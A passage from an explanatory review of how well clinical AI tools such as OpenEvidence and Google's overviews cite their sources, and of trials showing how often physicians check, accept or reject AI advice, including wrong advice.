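The high-risk group included possible emergencies, when a reader has little time to look for another source. The researchers created the risk groups themselves from HealthBench's themes. The overviews without citations also answered longer questions, averaging 74 words compared with 41 for those with citations, so question length may explain part of the pattern.

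Google's overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in the first five ordinary search results. They relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on sources such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service. The pages they cited scored lower than the ordinary results on four of six credibility criteria. Those criteria include named authors, references and dates, so, like the quality scores for point-of-care references, they don't show whether the medical content is correct.

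These percentages apply only to Google's overviews, not to OpenEvidence, which uses medical literature instead of the open web. Lotan and colleagues deliberately did not assess whether citations supported the answers in their study of OpenEvidence. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, found no problem with fabricated citations but lists "interpretive errors despite accurate citations" among the tool's limitations. The Wisconsin team's miscarriage question may be an example. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, physicians rated OpenEvidence highly for verifiability, but they had not checked each sentence against its source, so their ratings don't measure how often the sources support the answers.

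### Support, accuracy and certainty

Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against HealthBench's criteria, which physicians had written for each question. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of the points for completeness. An overview's accuracy score was unrelated to the share of its statements that its cited sources supported.

Citation support and accuracy could differ because a model can faithfully report a page that is wrong, or reproduce a correct fact from its training and attach the wrong link. But the way the researchers measured support would also have made a relationship hard to see. The 12,175 scored statements came from about 3,150 overviews with citations, or roughly four each, so one statement could change an overview's support rate by 25 points, and the classifier misjudged about one statement in five. The result is a strong reason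 not to treat good citations as proof of accuracy, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated.

Checking whether a source supports a claim can also miss overstatement. Suppose an AI writes "drug A reduces hospital admissions" and cites the invented review, which found low-certainty evidence that the drug "may reduce" them. A judge choosing between "supported" and "unsupported" could reasonably accept the sentence, because the review exists, is a good source, and reports an effect in that direction. But the sentence omits "may", the only word in the review's wording that signaled caution.

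A scale with more levels would help. *MedCite* (2025) uses a judge that can rate a source's support for a statement as full, partial or none, where "partial" means the source supports only part of the statement. The sentence about drug A could be rated "partial", but so could a sentence that states the certainty correctly and adds a wrong number. To measure overstatement, the judge would also have to be asked whether the sentence is more confident than the source.

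The number of citations makes it hard for doctors to do this checking themselves. OpenEvidence gave an average of 33 per prompt in the study by Lotan and colleagues. A doctor who spent two minutes on each would need more than an hour for one answer.

Quoting the relevant passage next to each claim would make checking much faster. *Evidotes* (2026) describes a research tool that does this for people who read health posts online. Of the 621 quotations its developers checked, 480 matched the source word for word and another 121 were close paraphrases. A match shows only that the passage came from the source, not that it justifies the claim. Paraphrases are also riskier than exact quotations, because similarity-matching software may accept one that omits the word "may". With the exact words on the screen, however, a doctor could see in a few seconds that the wording is "may reduce" in the review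 of drug A but "reduces" in the answer.

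## Whether clinicians check what the AI tells them

In surveys, most clinicians say they verify AI answers. But when NBC News asked doctors how often they open the links, most said they do so only after an unexpected result. In experiments, physicians who received wrong advice often followed it. In one study, they usually gave up a correct answer after reading a cited passage that seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

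### What the largest usage study measured

On 15 October 2026, *JAMA* published the first large study of how clinicians use an AI tool for medical information. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues analysed about 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Over that period, the number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265.

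Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports matching totals, with 51.9% of the questions concerning clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerning diagnosis. About a third of physicians' questions were about treatment, where the difference between "reduces" and "may reduce" matters most.

Between 35% and 88% of the questions, depending on the specialty, were about subjects outside the clinician's own field. The share was highest in emergency medicine, but that figure probably overstates how often emergency doctors ask about unfamiliar subjects, because they routinely treat heart attacks, strokes and infections that a classifier might assign to other specialties. Even at 35%, though, clinicians often ask about subjects on which they are less likely to notice a mistake.

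Relative to their numbers in the workforce, physicians within ten years of graduating were the heaviest users, followed by residents and fellows.

Jean Gabriel Jeannot (2026) points out in an article for Swiss doctors that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that the JAMA Network licenses content to the company. The study only described who used the tool and what they asked, so these ties are less worrying than they would be if it had assessed the quality of the answers.

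None of these three accounts mentions how often users opened a cited paper, although a website can easily record clicks. Nonalgorithmic lists checking among the things researchers still need to measure. According to Jeannot, an editorial published with the study warned that a citation doesn't guarantee that the tool has interpreted the paper correctly or that the finding applies to the patient.

### What clinicians say they do

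Surveys suggest that checking is common:

| Survey | Who answered | Share who say they check |
|---|---|---|
| Wolters Kluwer | Doctors and nurses | 77% verify AI output |
| ZoomRx | Early-career physicians | 69% always or usually compare it with other sources |
| ZoomRx | Mid-career physicians | 56% always or usually do so |
| *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training* | Medical students and residents | 67% compare it with validated sources most of the time or always |

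The first figure comes from Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*. The company owns UpToDate, which it lists among the sources clinicians use to confirm AI answers, so it benefits if clinicians believe they need a second source. The 77% also doesn't measure how often clinicians check, and could include a doctor who looks up one answer in twenty.

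In the same survey, 73% of clinicians were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer without an outside source. Only 27% knew of any published AI policy at their workplace, and 35% of that group, or about 9% of all respondents, knew of guidelines for validating AI output. Most clinicians therefore appear to decide for themselves what counts as checking.

ZoomRx suggests that mid-career physicians check less because they use AI to confirm and fill in what they already know, whereas 45% of early-career physicians begin their research with it. That is plausible, and if correct, the lower figure isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. The students and residents in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training* may have reported good habits partly because they knew what a careful doctor was supposed to answer.

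Surveys of AI users also leave out some of the most cautious clinicians. For *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues surveyed 54 clinicians at one hospital in Atlanta. Eighteen didn't use AI. Fourteen of them preferred other resources, such as PubMed, and seven had concerns about accuracy. Most of the 36 users turned to AI in fewer than a quarter of their patient encounters.

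Interviews describe checking in more detail than the surveys do. Most doctors told NBC News that they click OpenEvidence's links only when they get an unexpected result, according to Gizmodo's *Your doctor is most likely consulting this free AI chatbot, report says*. That "most" is a small number of doctors, because NBC spoke to just over two dozen people, some of them administrators or students, according to beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. Their answers don't necessarily conflict with the surveys, because a doctor who opens links only after an unexpected result still verifies some answers.

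In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands described checking answers by rereading them, relying on their own knowledge or gut feeling, and asking the model further questions. Some also looked at the sources the model listed. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, German trainees in general practice most often mentioned comparing the answer with guidelines and other established resources. One trainee said that noticing a mistake requires "a certain amount of knowledge".

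That trainee's remark applies to most of these methods. A gut feeling about a drug dose is nearly useless to someone who has never prescribed the drug, though it is useful to someone who prescribes it every week. Asking the model to reconsider isn't an independent check, because the same model gives both answers.

It isn't clear whether clinicians check AI answers less than they used to check UpToDate, because none of these surveys or interviews covered how often people open the references in an UpToDate article. Even if the rates were the same, the risks would differ, because an UpToDate article has already been peer reviewed, while the doctor who asked may be the only person who reads an AI's answer.

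### What physicians did with the AI's advice in NOHARM

Researchers can learn more by recording what physicians do with an AI's advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study of this kind, run in April 2026 and added to a later version of the paper. The study used the cases from the NOHARM safety test, in which clinical AI tools made fewer severe errors than general models.

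The study included 101 US generalist physicians, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. For two cases, they could search the internet and use point-of-care references but not AI. For another two, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4. For the other two, they could use anything they liked, including commercial clinical AI tools. The researchers randomised the order and scored all 606 plans against actions that specialists had rated, giving more weight to mistakes that could do more harm.

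Physicians wrote better plans in both conditions that allowed AI, but the gains were modest, and many physicians made little use of the help. They sent at least one message to GPT-5.4 in 222 of the 404 cases where they were allowed to use AI, and averaged 1.8 exchanges when they used it.

Longer conversations weren't associated with better plans (correlation −0.08, p = 0.24). This is a weak test of whether further questions help, because physicians may have asked more about the cases they found hardest. But the result doesn't support the interviewed doctors' habit of checking an answer by questioning the model.

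Physicians also left out many good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all its recommendations to their plans, including any bad ones, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4 did in the same conversations. The physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's recommendations each included useful actions that the other lacked.

So physicians can do worse by trusting an AI too little as well as too much. The chat records don't show why physicians left out so much of the AI's good advice. They may have considered a suggestion and rejected it, thought it too obvious to write down, or not read that far. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. The study also didn't record whether physicians checked GPT-5.4's advice against another source before accepting or rejecting it.

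In other trials, too, physicians gained less from AI than its own performance would suggest. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model didn't significantly improve diagnosis, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI helped physicians whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

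Checking citations may not catch omissions, which caused more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors in NOHARM. If an answer recommends the right drug but omits a crucial blood test, every citation in it can be accurate and relevant. A doctor who opened them all might still not learn about the test, but might find it by looking up the condition in a separate reference.

### Trials in which the advice was wrong

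NOHARM used a strong model that mostly gave good advice. To test whether physicians catch mistakes, researchers have to show them incorrect advice. Researchers usually describe the results in terms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

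| | Original advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases without errors. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the reasoning score on those cases was about 28 points lower (2 × 14.0).

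Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, but without a group that had no AI, their trial can't separate the harm done by the errors from the loss of useful advice. On the three altered cases, one group got bad advice and the other got good advice. A physician who ignored the AI completely would have avoided the errors but also missed the help, and might therefore have scored below the group with good advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so it shows only that the training didn't fully protect the physicians who received it, not that the training was useless.

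*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that had more extreme results. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI, and 12 of 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience helped a good deal, but even they were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. This experiment also lacks unaided readings for comparison, but the lack of a correct suggestion could hardly explain the inexperienced readers' fall to 19.8%.

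Doctors may not find advice more persuasive because it comes from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they thought an AI or a human specialist had made them. Doctors are used to acting on a specialist's advice without repeating the specialist's work. That is often sensible with a colleague, who has examined the patient and shares responsibility for the outcome, but an AI hasn't examined the patient and doesn't share that responsibility.

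Two studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. That is 0.2% of all readings but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. The 10% figure is more relevant to checking, because it shows how often pathologists adopted the AI's mistakes.

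*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reported an automation bias rate of about 7% in its experiment. These results can't simply be averaged with the mammography figures, because the studies counted different things. Researchers who plant errors may also choose particularly convincing ones, or plant so many that participants become suspicious. But the results vary too widely for any single rate to describe how often doctors in general accept wrong advice.

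### When a cited passage supports the wrong answer

Most of these trials gave physicians a recommendation without sources. OpenEvidence and similar tools provide citations so that physicians can catch mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when physicians read the sources.

Researchers built CORA, a tool that retrieves passages from skin disease guidelines and a dermatology textbook and answers questions with citations. Forty-six physicians who treat skin disease each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first gave their own answer. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and had to rate whether each passage supported the answer. Finally, they could keep or change their own answer.

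This design records what each physician thought before seeing the AI's advice, which solves the problem in the Pakistani trial. The mistakes were also CORA's own, not planted by the researchers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Checking the citations helped physicians see which answers to be suspicious of. For 192 questions, three physicians had rated whether the passages supported CORA's answer, and the researchers used the majority rating. CORA was wrong 7.1% of the time when at least one passage supported its answer and 34.2% of the time when none did, almost five times as often.

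The danger was in the wrong answers that seemed to have support:

| | Physician thought a passage supported CORA's answer | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician first wrong: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician first right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians who had the correct answer almost always kept it if the sources looked unhelpful, but 15 of 23 gave it up if a passage seemed to support the mistake. Checking the sources, as advocates of citations ask doctors to do, had made their answers worse.

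A passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the claim. Chanda and colleagues think physicians often failed to notice when this happened. Their argument that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer goes a little too far, because the questions came from existing exam collections, and a current guideline might contradict an old answer key. A physician who followed the guideline would then have been marked wrong for a correct answer.

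The figure of 15 out of 23 is also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 17% to 53% for the share who kept their answer. The researchers didn't assign supportive and unsupportive passages at random. Physicians who were already unsure of their answer may have been more willing both to see support in a passage and to change their minds. An experiment that paired the same wrong answers with different passages could show how much of the effect comes from the citations.

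Other evidence supports this. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which people trusted AI answers more when they had citations, even randomly chosen ones, though those people weren't medical experts. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians' satisfaction with answers to complex medical questions didn't correlate with objective measures of citation quality. The paper concludes that physicians' approval shouldn't serve as the check on the output of decision-support tools. That is a reasonable inference about general impressions, but a physician who looks for a particular fact in a cited paper might do better.

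The same data are also evidence against checking. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so physicians would have done better by copying all its answers than by using their own judgement, which got 82.6% right. In NOHARM, accepting all of GPT-5.4's suggestions would likewise have improved the plans. If an AI is right more often than its user, rejecting its advice will do harm on average unless the user can tell which answers are wrong.

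This is a good argument against rejecting advice on a hunch, but it doesn't justify copying every answer. An average counts all mistakes equally, and one fatal dose can matter more than many small improvements. The argument also depends on physicians being poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, as they were in Chanda and colleagues' study. When the sources looked unhelpful, physicians with a right answer rejected CORA's wrong one in 23 of 25 cases, but those with a wrong answer rejected CORA's right one in 33 of 50. Sources that showed more clearly whether an answer was right could make physicians' judgement more valuable.

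### Explanations, ratings and warnings

Developers could try to make mistakes easier to notice, for example by having the AI explain its answers, but an explanation can also persuade clinicians to accept a wrong answer. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

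A warning about a particular answer seems more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Like those in Pakistan, they assessed six cases and could consult an AI whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. This trial used ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced the ratings.

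Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval runs from a trivial benefit to one about as large as the loss in the Pakistani trial. Because the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, it is unclear from the trial which of them helped.

It also doesn't show that the warnings led anyone to check more. A red light could have improved a physician's score just by showing which recommendations to ignore. That would still be useful, but the physician would be trusting three other AIs instead of ChatGPT. If all three made the same mistake as ChatGPT, just as GUIDE's two agents sometimes made the same mistake, the light could be green for a wrong answer, and the physician might be less careful than with no light.

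Chanda and colleagues propose warnings that concern the evidence more directly. A tool could flag answers for which it found little relevant material, or show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same topic. It could also require the doctor to complete a specific check before changing an answer. They didn't test these ideas in their study.

None of these trials tested whether a stated GRADE level changes how carefully doctors check. A GRADE level may confuse doctors if it is the only signal because, unlike the traffic light, it describes the studies and not how likely the AI is to be right. If an AI misread a review and reported high certainty for a treatment that barely works, the label could discourage the doctor from checking the answer.

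### Whether checking cancels the time saved

The usual objection to expecting doctors to check AI answers is that they use AI to save time, and would save none if they had to verify everything it wrote. OpenEvidence often cites dozens of papers in one answer, and doctors don't have time to read them all in a clinic. The medical software company epocrates notes that a doctor can check an answer about one guideline much more easily than a summary of a large body of research.

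The objection is strongest if the doctor checks every answer. The average time saved per answer is:

time saved = time the AI saves before checking − (share of answers checked × time per check)

Suppose an AI answer saves 4 minutes compared with looking the question up in a reference, and checking it takes 3 minutes. A clinician who checks every answer saves 1 minute per question, while one who checks 30% of them saves an average of 4 − 0.9 = 3.1 minutes. If a check takes 5 minutes, a clinician who checks every answer spends 1 minute more per question than if they had used the reference, but one who checks 30% still saves an average of 2.5 minutes.

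The evidence that AI saves clinicians time is weak. In the diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with the language model were 82 seconds faster per case, but the confidence interval ran from 195 seconds faster to 31 seconds slower. Reading a single source could use up an 82-second saving. In a later trial on patient management, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. The objection therefore depends on a saving that these trials didn't clearly find, although they tested older models on complex cases, and a quick question to OpenEvidence may well save more time.

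In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't significantly change how often pathologists showed automation bias, perhaps because there were too few cases to detect a difference. But it seemed to make the resulting errors worse, so checking may matter most when clinicians are short of time.

Checking selectively saves much of the effort, and the doctors who told NBC that they open links after an unexpected result already do it. Data from Chanda and colleagues suggest that this approach is more effective than it sounds. Physicians and CORA must have disagreed in at least 219 of the 736 decisions (30%), because one was right and the other wrong. A physician who investigated only disagreements would therefore have looked into all 48 decisions in which CORA could have led a physician to abandon a correct answer.

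The rule fails when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, because the AI's answer doesn't surprise the physician. In another 44 decisions, CORA and the physician were both wrong at first, and none of those physicians ended up with the right answer.

It also requires the doctor to have an answer in mind. The physicians in that study were working in their own field and had to commit to an answer before CORA replied. A doctor asking about an unfamiliar drug may have no answer to compare with the AI's. Relying on AI could make this more common, though the evidence is indirect. Nonalgorithmic describes a brain-imaging experiment at University College London in which 36 young adults looked at pictures. When they knew they would get a reminder later, their brain activity usually resembled that of people who had been told to forget. The long-term effect is unknown, and remembering pictures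 for a few moments is very different from learning medicine.

For questions outside a doctor's own field, a better rule would be to check any claim that would change the treatment, such as a dose or a reason not to give a drug. The doctor could look it up in a curated reference instead of reading only the passages the AI chose, since the reference might also include something the AI left out. This would take longer than clicking a link, but it would be necessary only for the few claims on which the decision depends.
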